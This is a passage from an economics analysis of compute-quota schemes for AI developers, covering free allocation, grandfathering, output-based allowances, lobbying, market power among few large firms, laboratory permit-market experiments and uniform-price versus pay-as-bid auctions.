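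Giving a large buyer free quotas can greatly reduce its influence. The estimates of OpenAI's share of running compute ranged from 8% to 18%. Suppose that OpenAI ends up using 18% of the quotas and that the elasticity of the other buyers' demand is 0.5. If OpenAI has to buy all its quotas, its influence is 0.44. If the regulator gives it 11% of the cap free, it buys only the remaining 7%, and its influence falls to 0.17.

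### The information the regulator would need

The regulator must give the large buyer five quotas to remove the buyer's influence completely, and it must know both demand lines to calculate that number. Hahn's remedy therefore requires the regulator to know private demand information, but trade was useful because the regulator didn't know it.

Montero doubts that such a regulator often exists, and adds that politics would prevent even a well-informed one from constantly adjusting the allocation. With several large firms, the regulator would have to give each one exactly its efficient amount. Public documents give only hints about that amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the company values a unit of research compute at more than the unit would earn from customers. This inference gives a lower limit on one point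 of the company's demand line.

However, the regulator does not have to be exactly right. If it misses the efficient allocation by e quotas, the loss in the running example is e² without trade but only e²/9 with trade, even though the large buyer exploits its position. With trade, a mistake of two quotas leads to a loss of 0.44 out of 75. A rough guess at a firm's needs would remove most of the inefficiency, although it could still transfer a lot of money to the wrong firm.

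The large buyer also needs to know how the small buyers will respond to the price before it can calculate its best purchase. Hahn thought it premature to conclude that a large buyer would always hold back from buying, because in practice the buyer would have to guess the others' demand and might be able to buy more quotas later from other firms.

The regulator can learn the right allocation from trading if the large buyer thinks only about the current year. Suppose the regulator gives the large buyer no free quotas in the first year, and each year after that gives it as many as it held at the end of the year before. The large buyer then holds 3.33 quotas in the first year, 4.44 in the second and 4.81 in the third. The allocation approaches five, even though the regulator never sees a demand line.

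A firm that understood the rule would behave differently, because each quota it held this year would bring it a free one next year. Suppose the large buyer values next year's money at 90% of this year's, while the small buyers still look only at the current year. The large buyer would gradually build up its holding to about 9.1 quotas. At that point the price is also 9.1, which equals the value of keeping the last quota, made up of 0.9 in compute this year and 8.2 in free quota next year. Total value falls to 58, much lower than if the regulator had given the large buyer nothing.

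*Trading for the future* (Harstad and Eskeland, 2010) analyses this problem more generally. When firms expect the government to favour those that seem to need permits, they buy permits to appear needy, which pushes the price above the permits' current value in use. If pollution is very harmful and the government intervenes often, this distortion can exceed the gains from trade, and non-tradable permits then work better.

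### Allocation by past use

The simplest formula, which economists call grandfathering, gives each firm a fixed fraction of the compute it used in some earlier period. It needs no estimate of marginal values, and a firm's past use is some guide to its needs. But firms that expect the rule may use more compute beforehand to get a larger quota.

Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, model two periods, one before the market opens and one after. The first period has no regulation, but a firm knows that the market may open and that its free allocation will depend on what it does now. So it expands beyond the point where another unit is profitable. It stops when the loss on the last unit equals the value of the extra free quotas it brings, discounted for the delay and for the chance that the market never opens.

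In the running example, each side would use ten units without a scheme, because further compute would be worth less than it costs to run. Suppose firms expect half a quota for each unit of past use and a quota price of 5. If they put the chance of the scheme at 80% and value next period's money at 90% of today's, an extra unit of use brings in future quotas with an expected value today of 0.5 × 5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.8. Each side therefore expands to 11.8 units, and the formula would allocate 11.8 quotas in total, above the cap of ten. If the regulator restores the cap by cutting the rate, each side receives five quotas, the same as if neither had expanded, and has wasted 1.62 on computing that was not worth its cost.

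The damage can be much greater where the harm accumulates. In an earlier version of their paper, Costello and Grainger simulated a quota market for high-seas fishing and found that the expectation of grandfathering reduced welfare by 50% and fish stocks by 45%, compared with no regulation. These figures are a poor guide to compute, because chips do not deplete a breeding stock. But chips last for several years, and firms that bought too many during the race would still want quotas to run them.

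Regulators could base the allocation on a period before anyone expected the scheme. Costello and Grainger doubt that such a period is easy to find now that environmental markets are common, and they note that regulators may have no measurements from it. Governments have also failed to take this precaution. The European Union, for example, announced its carbon market in 2001 but based the first free permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which may have given companies a reason to pollute more during those years.

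For compute, 2025 might still work as the base year, since all three proposals discussed earlier appeared in 2026. Cloud companies' bills would show total use, but separating out inference or high-stakes training would be harder.

A baseline also goes out of date quickly in a fast-growing industry. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 7% of running compute and OpenAI 11%. If Anthropic's compute grew fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, the rates at which their spending has recently grown, Anthropic would have 53% of the two companies' combined compute after two years, but the 2025 baseline would give it only 39% of their combined quotas. Anthropic would have to buy more quotas, perhaps from OpenAI, and both would again have reason to move the price.

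Costello and Grainger suggest reversing the formula, so that firms that used less in the past receive more. This "reverse-grandfathering" works like a tax on use before the scheme begins, and at the right rate it gives firms the incentives they would have in a well-run market. But the heaviest users may be better off giving up their free allocation and continuing as before.

Hahn's model implies another objection to reverse-grandfathering for compute. The firms that need the most quotas would get the fewest free, so they would have to buy nearly all the quotas they use, and their power to hold down the price would be close to its maximum. Costello and Grainger do not consider this objection because they assume that firms take the price as given.

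### Allocation by current output

Bornstein and Bedi reject grandfathering in favour of their formula A = O × B × C, in which a company's allowance rises with its output. They suggest a rolling average like Europe's, which bases the allocation on two years of output. A company that performs more FLOPs uses up allowances but also earns new ones, so it recovers part of the price.

Let r be the allowance a company earns for each FLOP, as a fraction of the allowance that the FLOP uses up. Bornstein and Bedi's proof that their scheme reduces computing treats each company's allowance as a fixed number, which amounts to setting r at zero. If the allowance instead follows their own formula, and for simplicity arrives at once, the company's choice becomes

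x* = (k/(a + b(1 − r)))^(1/(k+1)).

As before, a is the running cost per FLOP, b is the allowance price and k describes how quickly performance losses shrink. With k = 1 and a and b both at 0.01, the company performs 10 units of computing without a scheme and 7.1 with a fixed allowance. Bornstein and Bedi mention benchmarks set at 90% of the average company's efficiency. If this means that an average company receives nine-tenths of the allowances it uses, r is 0.9 and it performs 9.5 units. If r is 1, it performs 10, the same as without a scheme. A company efficient enough to have an r of 1.2 performs 11.2, because the scheme pays it to compute more.

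These numbers assume a fixed allowance price, but the formula may not produce a price. Suppose every company has average efficiency and receives nine allowances for every ten it needs. If they all halve their computing, they need half as many allowances but also receive half as many, so they are still 10% short. They can close the gap only by using less power per FLOP. Once they have done so, the formula lets them expand without limit. This may suit Bornstein and Bedi, whose main aim is efficiency, but it would not suit a government that wanted to limit total compute for safety reasons.

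A regulator could keep the cap fixed by returning only some of the quotas in this way and selling the rest. In the running example, suppose each unit of compute earns 0.8 of a free quota and the regulator sells the other two quotas. Each unit then costs a firm only a fifth of the quota price. If all firms take the price as given, each side uses five units when its net cost is 5 per unit, so the quota price must rise to 25. The regulator collects 50 for two quotas, the same as if it had sold all ten at 5, so the higher price cancels the whole benefit of the free quotas.

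Market power does not fall either. The large buyer now buys only a fifth as many quotas for any level of use, but each costs five times as much, and the price moves five times as far when the buyer changes its use. It therefore still uses 3.33 units, as it would with no free quotas, and the same 2.78 is lost. A fixed free allocation weakens the motive to hold back because the firm keeps it however much it uses, whereas an allocation based on output shrinks when the firm uses less.

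Output-based allocation may still be justified when companies have market power over their customers. Such companies already produce too little, and a quota price makes them produce even less, so returning part of that price can help. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study of the American cement industry, which is concentrated and competes with imports from places without carbon limits. All four permit designs in the study reduced welfare when the damage from carbon dioxide was below $40 a tonne. Above that, allocations that changed over time produced a gain, as did a border tax. For compute, the argument depends on how much harm an extra unit does and how easily companies could move their computing abroad, and there is little evidence on either.

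The details of an output rule can also create odd incentives. Costello and Grainger cite work by Branger and colleagues on the European carbon market, where some plants raised production just to reach the minimum output required for their free permits. Bornstein and Bedi's FLOP threshold could have the same effect, since an efficient company just below it could gain by computing a little more.

### Lobbying for a larger share

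Officials have to choose the baseline year, the benchmark and the exceptions, and companies will try to influence those choices. In the running example, suppose the large buyer persuades the regulator to give it six free quotas instead of five. The large buyer gains 5.17 and the small buyers together lose 5.28. Total value falls by only 0.11, so the large buyer's incentive to lobby is almost fifty times the efficiency loss.

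*Permit markets with political and market distortions* (Dickson and MacKenzie, 2020) studies what happens when large firms both lobby for free permits and influence the permit price. The model has two large firms and many small ones. The large firms receive equal shares of one part of their free allocation and divide the rest in proportion to their spending on lobbying. For example, if they split three of six permits equally and one firm spends twice as much as the other on lobbying for the remaining three, it receives 3.5 permits in total and the other receives 2.5. The two then trade with the small firms.

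The firm that values permits more highly lobbies harder and receives more of them. If both firms are buyers, this reduces the distortion in trading, because the keener firm has less to buy. Its rival has more to buy, but the first effect is larger. Lobbying also reduces the distortion if the keener firm is a buyer and the other a seller. If both are sellers, lobbying increases the distortion by giving more permits to a firm that already had more than it wanted to keep. If the firms are identical, their efforts cancel out and don't affect trade.

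Under an old baseline, fast-growing AI developers would probably be buyers, so Dickson and MacKenzie's result seems somewhat reassuring. But their measure of efficiency excludes the cost of lobbying. They also fix the cap and the small firms' allocation, whereas real companies could lobby for a looser cap or for quotas that would otherwise go to smaller competitors.

Their result also assumes that both firms can lobby at the same cost, so that the one with the greater need wins more. British evidence suggests that connections matter too. Costello and Grainger cite a study by Rode of the first British allocations under the European carbon market, which companies could appeal. Companies with financial ties to members of the House of Commons increased their share of the permits, on average. If the best-connected AI company is not the one with the most valuable use for compute, lobbying could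 move the allocation further from the efficient one, even when all the large firms are buyers.

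## Trading when every participant is large

Hahn's model relies on small firms to buy what the large firm sells or sell what it buys. A broad compute scheme would include many small firms, but one that covered only the most advanced models might apply to just five developers, all large.

### Why the model needs small firms

The obvious way to add a second large firm is to have both announce how much they will buy or sell, then let the small firms clear the market. Montero credits this extension to Westskog, who used it in 1996 to study a carbon market between countries. Each large firm follows Hahn's condition and treats the other's announcement as fixed.

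Suppose two large firms each have the marginal value 10 − q from the running example. One has ten free quotas and the other has none, so the first should sell five to the second at a price of 5. Now suppose there are also small firms with a combined demand of k(10 − p), where k is their size relative to one large firm, and that they start with the 5k quotas they would want at that price.

If the large seller offers one more quota, only the small firms can take it, because the large buyer has already fixed its purchase. The small firms want k more quotas when the price falls by 1, so the price must fall by 1/k. A seller that sells x quotas therefore earns 5 − x/k on the last one, which is worth x to it if kept. The two are equal when

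x = 5k/(1 + k).

The large buyer's calculation gives the same answer. If the small firms together are as big as one large firm (k = 1), the large firms trade 2.5 quotas, half the efficient amount. They trade 0.45 if k is 0.1 and almost nothing if k is 0.001.

Montero's example has two polluters with identical costs. To halve pollution, the regulator gives one polluter enough permits for all its emissions and the other none. The cheapest solution is for each to cut its emissions by half. With small firms a thousandth of the size, however, the model predicts that the large firms trade 0.0005 permits instead of 0.5, so one polluter cleans up nearly all its emissions and the other almost none. The cost of cleaning up rises with the square of the amount, so this costs about 1, whereas cutting each polluter's emissions by half would cost ¼ + ¼ = ½. The predicted cost is about twice what the firms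 would pay if they bargained over the permits.

Two firms that could halve their joint costs would presumably talk to each other. The model rules this out by making every extra quota pass through the small firms, however few they are. There may also be no price that balances the market, for example if one large firm asks for four quotas, the other offers three, and the small firms hold only half a quota between them.

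### Letting every firm submit a demand schedule

A better model lets each firm respond to the price. Every firm submits a demand schedule listing how many quotas it wants at each price, and a market operator finds the single price at which the quantities demanded add up to the cap. If one firm tries to sell more, the price falls and its large rivals buy more, so the market can work without small firms. Robert Wilson studied such bids for auctions of shares in 1979, and Paul Klemperer and Margaret Meyer analysed competition in supply schedules in 1989. Malueg and Yates applied the idea to pollution permits in 2009.

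Suppose there are n firms, each with a marginal value of a − λq. The level a can differ between firms, but λ, the rate at which marginal value falls, is the same for all. Each firm starts with g free quotas and buys t more, where a negative t is a sale. Suppose also that each firm's schedule reduces its demand by c quotas when the price rises by 1.

A firm that wants one more quota must get it from the other n − 1 firms. Together they give up (n − 1)c quotas when the price rises by 1, so the price must rise by

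d = 1/((n − 1)c).

By Hahn's condition, the firm trades until its marginal value equals the price plus the effect of its last quota on the rest of its bill:

a − λ(g + t) = p + d × t.

Rearranging gives the amount it trades at each price:

t = (a − λg − p)/(λ + d).

This is the firm's schedule. When the price rises by 1, the firm buys 1/(λ + d) fewer quotas, so c must equal 1/(λ + d). Putting this into the formula for d gives

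d = (λ + d)/(n − 1), and therefore d = λ/(n − 2).

A price-taker would ignore its effect on the price (d = 0) and trade (a − λg − p)/λ. The large firm trades a fraction λ/(λ + d) = (n − 2)/(n − 1) of that amount. The price is the same as in a competitive market because buyers and sellers reduce their trades by the same proportion.

Each firm's trade therefore falls short by 1/(n − 1) of the efficient amount. The value lost grows with the square of the shortfall, so the firms lose 1/(n − 1)² of the possible gains from trade.

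| Number of equal firms | Trade, as a share of the efficient amount | Share of the gains from trade lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 67% | 11% |
| 6 | 80% | 4% |
| 11 | 90% | 1% |

With two firms, the formula gives no trade. Each firm can trade only with the other, and when one makes its schedule less responsive to the price, the other gains by doing the same, until neither responds. Vives (2009), in *Strategic Supply Function Competition with Private Information*, derives the same slope for firms that compete to supply a fixed quantity, and his derivation also requires at least three firms.

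In the running example, splitting each side into two equal firms gives four firms, each with a marginal value of 10 − 2q. If the two firms on one side start with all ten quotas, they should sell five, but they sell only 3.33, which reduces total value from 75 to 72.2. A single large firm selling to many small customers also sold 3.33 of its ten quotas and caused the same loss, but the price was 6.67. With four large firms, the price stays at 5.

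A regulator watching only the price would therefore see nothing wrong. Low trading volume could be a sign of the problem, but it could also mean the free allocation was close to efficient, leaving the firms little reason to trade. The regulator would again need private demand information to distinguish the two cases.

The number of firms can also be a misleading guide to the loss when firms differ in size. Suppose the large firm in the running example starts with all ten quotas, and two equal firms replace the small buyers. The large firm then sells only 2.19 quotas, at a price of 6.10, and the loss is 7.9, or 32% of the possible gains from trade. Three equal firms would lose 25%. The two buyers hold out for a lower price and partly get it, but the loss is larger than when the buyers were small and only the large firm had market power.

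Dickson and Tonin (2018), in *An Introduction to Imperfect Competition via Bilateral Oligopoly*, model a market in which every buyer and seller can influence the price. When the number of buyers increases and the sellers stay fixed, the buyers lose their influence but the sellers keep theirs. Admitting many smaller users to a compute scheme would therefore weaken buyers' ability to lower the price by holding back purchases, but it would not by itself limit the market power of a few companies that held most of the quotas.

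Five equal developers would lose about 6% of the gains from trade. That seems tolerable, particularly as these are only the gains left after the free allocation, not the whole value of compute. Vives suggests that a subsidy that rises with the square of each firm's quantity could remove the distortion. In the example with four firms, such a subsidy on trades would cost 8.33 to recover a loss of 2.78. It would also pay firms to sell quotas to each other and buy them back.

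### How much freedom to give bidders

The results depend on which schedules firms may submit. In Malueg and Yates's model, as Montero describes it, each firm submits a straight-line schedule and can change its height but not its slope. Buyers understate their demand, and sellers overstate how much they want to keep. The firms therefore trade too little, though the shortfall is reasonable, and their reports approach the truth as the number of firms grows. If each firm starts with its efficient allocation, no firm trades and no efficiency is lost, as in Hahn's model.

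Fixing the slope weakens market power. If the required slope is the true one, each firm knows that its rivals will respond to the price as fully as price-takers would. By the same derivation, firms then trade (n − 1)/n of the efficient amount, so four firms trade 75% instead of 67%, and even two firms trade half. However, to impose this rule, a market operator would need to know how quickly each firm's marginal value falls.

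Montero finds it suspicious that Malueg and Yates's model always predicts the competitive price, regardless of how many firms there are or who holds the permits at the start. He attributes this partly to the restriction that firms choose only one feature of their bid schedules, for which he sees no reason beyond convenience. If firms could choose both height and slope, he expects many equilibria, meaning sets of bids in which no firm would want to change its bid alone, and the perfectly competitive outcome would be one of them.

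This happens because a firm that is certain of the price has no reason to prefer one quantity over another at any other price, even though those quantities determine how far its rivals can move the price. Suppose all four firms know the price will be 5. If their schedules respond ten times as strongly to price as in the equilibrium derived above, no firm can move the price much, and they trade 95% of the efficient amount. If the schedules respond a tenth as strongly, they trade 17% of it. In both cases, no firm can gain by changing its own bid.

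Uncertainty can narrow this range. If a firm doesn't know where the price will settle, any point on its schedule might matter, so it has to choose all of them well. The linear schedule derived above meets this requirement because it satisfies Hahn's condition at every price. Klemperer and Meyer showed that uncertainty can leave a single equilibrium, but, as Vives notes, only if there is no limit to how large the surprises might be.

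Developers would be unsure of one another's demand, so the extreme outcomes are less likely than in a model where they know it. But Montero's objection still matters when interpreting data from such a market. If trade were inefficient, the regulator would not know whether the cause was the free allocation, which has an obvious remedy, or the particular equilibrium the firms had reached, which does not.

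### What private information adds

The losses so far come from firms' influence on the price and would occur even if everyone's demand were public. Private information can also cause losses. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a seller with one item and a single buyer, where each knows only its own value for the item and either might value it more. They proved that no trading rule can always give the item to whoever values it more if both sides are free to refuse and no outsider adds money.

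Suppose that a quota is worth 7 to the buyer and 4 to the seller. If the buyer had to pay its own bid, it would understate the quota's value. A trading rule can remove this incentive by charging the buyer 4, the lowest bid that would still have won the quota. For the same reason, the rule must pay the seller 7, the highest price it could have asked without losing the sale. This leaves a shortfall of 3 that someone must cover. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rule can avoid a shortfall on average if it completes every worthwhile trade.

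The loss can be moderate under a good rule. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the best rule that needs no outside subsidy completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 2.5, and it achieves 84% of the possible gains. The theorem still weakens Montero's comparison with bargaining, because that comparison assumes that the two polluters can reach an efficient agreement. Two AI companies that concealed their demand from each other could fail to agree on a sale that would benefit both.

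With three or more firms and linear schedules, private information may do no further harm. If each firm knows exactly what compute is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the others, then in Vives's model the firms submit the same schedules as they would if all values were public. This is because a schedule already contains the firm's best response to every price, and rivals' values matter to the firm only through the price. The result requires that firms know how quickly their rivals' marginal values fall and are unsure only about the level of those values. Vives calls that assumption crucial for keeping the model tractable.

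Developers may also be unsure what a quota is worth to them. For example, each might have its own imperfect forecast of how much customers will pay for AI agents next year. A developer would then take a high quota price as a sign that others had seen more optimistic forecasts. It would raise its own estimate of a quota's value and cut its purchases by less than it otherwise would. This makes the price move further when its rivals buy or sell, so they trade less.

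In the published version of the paper, Vives (2011) reports that firms' schedules become steeper, meaning less responsive to the price, as their costs become more closely correlated. He studies sellers, but the same reasoning applies to buyers. The working paper gives a measure of the effect, which he calls M:

M = nρσ_ε² / ((1 − ρ)(σ_ε² + (1 + (n − 1)ρ)σ_θ²)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the firms' values, σ_θ² is the variance of those values and σ_ε² is the variance of the errors in the firms' own forecasts. If forecasts are perfect or values are unrelated, M is zero. By Vives's formula for the slope, the firms trade (n − 2 − M)/(n − 1) of the amount that would be efficient if they pooled their forecasts. The share of the gains lost is ((1 + M)/(n − 1))².

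The effect can be large. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the forecast errors have the same variance as the values. With six firms, M is 1.33, trade falls from 80% of the efficient amount to 53%, and the loss rises from 4% to 22%. The loss rises from 6% to 32% with five firms, and from 1% to 7% with eleven. With three firms, n − 2 − M is zero, so there is no linear equilibrium.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for compute. But the value of compute to different developers surely depends on some of the same things, such as customers' demand for AI and the pace of technical progress. The 6% loss for five developers is therefore probably an underestimate, even if the firms are equal in size.

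Better public information can reduce trade. In Vives's model, a public forecast that narrows the range of possible values without improving firms' own forecasts makes firms rely more on the price for information. If σ_θ² halves in the example with six firms, trade falls from 53% to 36% of the efficient amount, though the amount at stake also shrinks. If the variance of firms' own forecast errors halves instead, trade rises to 65%. A regulator that published forecasts of demand for AI could therefore unintentionally reduce quota trading, while clearer rules about which computing needs a quota would help each firm work out what a quota is worth to it.

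### Laboratory markets

The closest evidence on how large traders would behave comes from experiments in which volunteers trade permits for cash. Most use a continuous double auction, in which anyone can post or accept an offer to buy or sell at any time, so different units may sell at different prices. Economists hoped this format would restrain large traders, because a buyer can refuse a high price and wait for a better one.

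*Market Power in Tradable Emission Markets* (Cason, Gangadharan and Duke, 2002) reviews experiments by Vernon Smith in 1981 in which a single seller faced several buyers. Prices ended up near the competitive level, although the traders exchanged fewer units. Smith attributed the low prices to buyers who exercised market power of their own by holding back demand.

Large traders were more successful at moving prices in later experiments. In an experiment by Ledyard and Szakaly-Moore, strong monopolists still achieved about 25% of the possible price increase in the last period. Brown-Kruse, Elliott and Godby told the large trader about the others' costs. By the end, single sellers had achieved 40% of the possible price increase, and single buyers had achieved 166% of the predicted price reduction. A buyer can exceed 100% because the prediction assumes it pays the same price for every unit.

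Muller, Mestelman and colleagues ran 24 markets of ten periods each, in eight sessions, for *Can Double Auctions Control Monopoly and Monopsony Power in Emissions Trading Markets?* (2002). They created market power by merging five buyers into one or five sellers into one. Within each session, the same people traded under competition and under market power, then under the original conditions again, so differences between groups of people could not explain the results. Average prices rose when there was one seller and fell when there was one buyer. Profits shifted to the large trader, but the total gains from trade did not change significantly. Their 1999 working paper, *Can auctions control market power in emissions trading markets*, reports that single buyers used their power most effectively.

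Muller and colleagues explain this as price discrimination. Opening prices moved much more than closing prices, which suggests that the large trader made its most profitable deals first and then accepted worse terms. In the running example, a seller with all ten quotas could sell the first for nearly 10 and each later one for a little less, stopping after five. It would collect up to 37.5 instead of the 25 it would get at a single price of 5. Each side would still end up with five quotas and the total value would be 75, but the small buyers would gain almost nothing. A double auction might therefore suit a regulator who cared only about efficiency. It would be less attractive to one who also wanted to help academics and small companies get compute, as Bornstein and Bedi do.

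Cason and colleagues tested a proposed nitrogen market for Port Phillip Bay, near Melbourne, where one company's sewage plant produced about 94% of the emissions from point sources. They ran 24 sessions with students, each with four buyers and either one or two sellers. They created the second seller by giving one of the smaller firms extra permits. Theory predicted a price between 391 and 512 experimental dollars under competition, and 905 if the sellers acted as a monopoly.

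Prices fell during the sessions, towards an estimated 516 with two sellers and about 72 higher with one, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cason and colleagues conclude that the market was usually much closer to competition than to monopoly, but their benchmark favours that conclusion. They acknowledge that the true competitive price is 391, and that prices above it leave the large seller with unsold permits. Relative to 391, two sellers achieved about 24% of the possible price increase, and a single seller about 38%.

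Their efficiency results are less reassuring than the prices. In the sessions with one seller, the traders' share of the possible gains did not differ significantly from the 83% predicted for a monopoly. Outcomes varied widely between sessions because they depended heavily on one or two people. Telling the large seller about the buyers' values made no detectable difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that better information explained the stronger market power in earlier experiments.

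*The Influence of Information and Experience on Market Power in Emissions Trading* (Sturm, 2018) also finds that information about the market's structure made little difference, but experience did. With inexperienced traders, the double auction was efficient and the large side captured much of the profit through price discrimination. With experienced traders, efficiency rose and the large side's power declined strongly, although in some groups it still made more than the competitive profit. Companies that traded compute quotas every week would soon be experienced, but they could also wait much longer for a good price than students in an experimental session of about an hour.

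These experiments mostly put one or two large traders against several smaller ones. *Bilateral Oligopoly in Pollution Permit Markets* (Schnier, Doyle and colleagues, 2014) instead tested the model in which everyone submits a schedule. Participants recognised that they could gain by misreporting their demand, but they misreported less than the theory predicts. Efficiency did not depend on the number of traders, which contradicts the formula 1/(n − 1)², under which a larger market should be clearly more efficient. In some cases, one side of the market captured more of the gains than the other. *Market power, private information, and the optimal scale of pollution permit markets* (Yates, Doyle and colleagues, 2013) similarly concludes from a model of North Carolina's Neuse River that the market's performance is not very sensitive to its structure.

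The number of competitors mattered more in a recent simulation. Eschenbaum and Greber (2026), in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, trained neural networks to trade electricity on a local platform where some participants owned batteries. The community's cost of trading with the outside grid was about 6% higher when the networks accounted for their influence on the price than when they took the price as given. Most of this increase disappeared when three owners held the storage instead of one. Showing participants past prices helped price-takers coordinate, but it more than doubled the extra cost from market power. Unlike students, the networks could practise against one another until none had much to gain from changing strategy, so their behaviour may be a better guide to how companies that trade with software would behave.

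## Auctioning quotas to a few large bidders

Selling the quotas, as Christoph and Plan A propose, raises money for the public, and the regulator doesn't have to guess each firm's needs. But an auction makes every firm a buyer, and a large developer that starts with no quotas has a strong reason to understate its demand.

### Demand reduction

In a uniform-price auction, each firm submits a demand schedule, the auctioneer finds the clearing price, and every winner pays that price for every unit. In the running example, an honest large buyer would ask for 10 − p quotas at each price p. Hahn's condition for a buyer with no free quotas, 10 − q = p + q, leads it to ask for only

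q = (10 − p)/2,

half of what it wants at each price. The result is the familiar one: the large buyer takes 3.33 quotas, the price falls from 5 to 3.33, and the regulator's revenue falls from 50 to 33.3.

Economists call this demand reduction. The large buyer bids almost the full value of 10 for its first unit, but where the auction clears, it bids 3.33 for a unit worth 6.67. An observer could not detect this underbidding even from the full bid schedule, because an honest price-taker with a marginal value of 10 − 2q would submit the same schedule.

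Governments have sometimes overlooked the problem. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) quotes a 1992 report in which the US Treasury and other agencies claimed that uniform pricing would let bids reflect investors' true preferences. That is correct for a single item sold at the second-highest bid, because the winner's own bid never sets the price. But when a firm wants several units, its bid for the fourth can set the price it pays for the first three.

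Ausubel and colleagues illustrate this with two bidders and two identical items. Each bidder values both items equally, at some amount between 0 and 100 that only it knows. The price of each item is the highest losing bid. If each bidder bids its full value for one item and zero for the other, each gets one item free. Neither gains by raising its second bid, because the higher price it would probably pay for the first item outweighs the chance of winning another. If the values are 90 and 30, the items produce a total value of 120, instead of 180 if the bidder with the higher value had won both.

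Honest bidding is also an equilibrium in that example. But if each bidder values a second item less than the first, as with compute quotas in the running example, honest bidding is no longer an equilibrium. The zero-price outcome is then the only equilibrium in which both bidders follow the same rule and never bid less when their values are higher.

Wilson found in 1979 that a uniform-price auction can have equilibria with prices far below the competitive level, even with many bidders. Suppose ten identical firms compete for ten quotas, and each firm's marginal value falls from 10 to 5 over its first unit. Each bids its true value for one unit and nothing for any more, so the price is zero and each gains 7.5. To get more, a firm would have to beat a rival's bid of 5 and would then pay 5 for its first unit as well, so no firm wants to. However, the firms would have to coordinate on this pattern,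 and a minimum price would limit their gains.

### Several large bidders

For a less extreme prediction, Ausubel and colleagues use the linear equilibrium from the model in which every trader is large. With n equal bidders, each with a marginal value of a − λq, a firm's bid for its q-th unit is

a − λq(n − 1)/(n − 2).

To see the effect of the number of bidders alone, keep total demand fixed. The first unit is worth 10 to each firm, and when the firms share the ten quotas equally, one more is worth 5. The auction then clears at

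10 − 5(n − 1)/(n − 2).

| Equal bidders | Clearing price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 33.3 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 4.38 | 43.8 |
| Many price-takers | 5 | 50 |

When large firms traded free quotas with one another, the price stayed at 5 because buyers held back demand as much as sellers held back supply. In an auction, the regulator offers the same ten quotas whatever the bids, so only the buyers hold back, and the price falls. With five equal developers, the regulator would lose a third of its revenue.

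Equal bidders still receive equal shares, which is the efficient allocation, so the bidders gain the revenue the regulator loses. But the price now understates the value of another quota. With four bidders, the price is 2.5, although another quota would be worth 5 to any of them. A regulator that used the price to judge how tightly the cap binds would think it half as tight as it is.

When the bidders are unequal, the auction also gives some quotas to the wrong firms. Suppose that one of five developers has a marginal value of 15 − 2.5q and each of the others has 8.75 − 2.5q. The efficient allocation is 4 quotas for the high-value developer and 1.5 for each of the others. In the auction, the high-value developer gets 3.5 and the others get 1.625 each, because the firm that buys the most has the most reason to understate its demand. Another quota would then be worth 6.25 to the high-value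 developer and 4.69 to each of the others. The loss in total value is only 0.39 out of 81.25, but revenue falls by 16.7. The running example had a larger loss of value, 2.78 out of 75, because the small buyers there did not understate their demand at all.

These figures require every firm to know how quickly its rivals' marginal values fall. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) note that equilibrium bids are usually too hard to compute when firms have private information about several features of their demand. Real bidders must then use simpler methods. Still, Ausubel and colleagues cite studies of Turkish government debt auctions and the Texas electricity market in which the linear equilibrium described the data well. Experiments also support the effect of the number of bidders. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) finds that more bidders or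 more units can significantly lessen demand reduction. In sales of sports cards with more than two bidders, demand reduction shrank with competition but did not vanish.

Radio spectrum auctions provide evidence from companies with billions at stake, although they used rising bids over multiple rounds and the licences were not always identical. In an American auction in 1994, the paging company PageNet cut its bidding from three large licences to two while the price was still below what a third was worth to it, because it expected a third bid to drive up the price of all of them. In Germany in 1999, the two main bidders split ten blocks of spectrum equally after two rounds. One bidder proposed the split in the first round, and the other accepted it in the second.

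A firm can also misjudge when to settle for less. In the German auction of August 2000, Deutsche Telekom kept bidding for three blocks for some 40 rounds when it could probably have ended the sale by settling for two. It eventually bought two anyway and paid about $2 billion extra. Three months later, essentially the same companies bid in Austria. Bidding there started at one-seventh of the final German price per person and ended only 15% higher.

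### Paying one's own bid

The main alternative is the pay-as-bid auction, in which each winner pays the amount it bid for each unit. Ausubel and colleagues cite a survey in which 24 of 48 countries sold government debt only this way and nine used only uniform pricing. Firms understate their values here too, because a firm that bid its full value for every unit would gain nothing. Each firm instead tries to bid just enough to win.

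This flattens the demand schedules, which weakens market power. If most firms bid close to the expected clearing price, a large buyer can win another quota by slightly outbidding them. The extra bid also leaves the cost of its other quotas unchanged.

In Ausubel and colleagues' model of identical bidders, pay-as-bid always raises more revenue on average than uniform pricing. The bidders know one another's demand and are unsure only how much is for sale. A government would announce a compute cap in advance, leaving little uncertainty about supply. As that uncertainty shrinks, their bidding formula implies that each firm in the example above bids close to 5 for all its units. Revenue therefore approaches 50 with any number of bidders, compared with 25 for four bidders under uniform pricing.

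But this model leaves out private demand information, and the ranking can reverse when bidders differ. In another two-item example, one bidder's value for each item lies between 0 and 80 and the other's between 40 and 80. Pay-as-bid raises 62 on average, while the uniform-price auction raises 73 in the equilibrium where bidders bid their true values. The uniform-price auction also has a zero-revenue equilibrium in this case. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that the choice must be based on evidence from the market in question. Past experiments have slightly favoured uniform pricing for revenue, except when demand falls steeply. Developers that must pay for their chips whether or not they use them would probably have steep demand, so that exception could matter for compute.

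Pay-as-bid is also harder on small bidders, because profit depends on guessing the clearing price, and large bidders are better at that. Under uniform pricing, a small company can bid what a quota is worth to it and pay the same price as everyone else, and it gains when its large rivals hold back. When the US Treasury tried uniform pricing, the share bought by the five largest bidders fell by ten percentage points. This is a good reason to use uniform pricing in a scheme meant to help academics and small companies, even if it raises somewhat less revenue. The loss might be small if uniform pricing attracted more bidders. In the table above, going from four bidders to six raises revenue by half.

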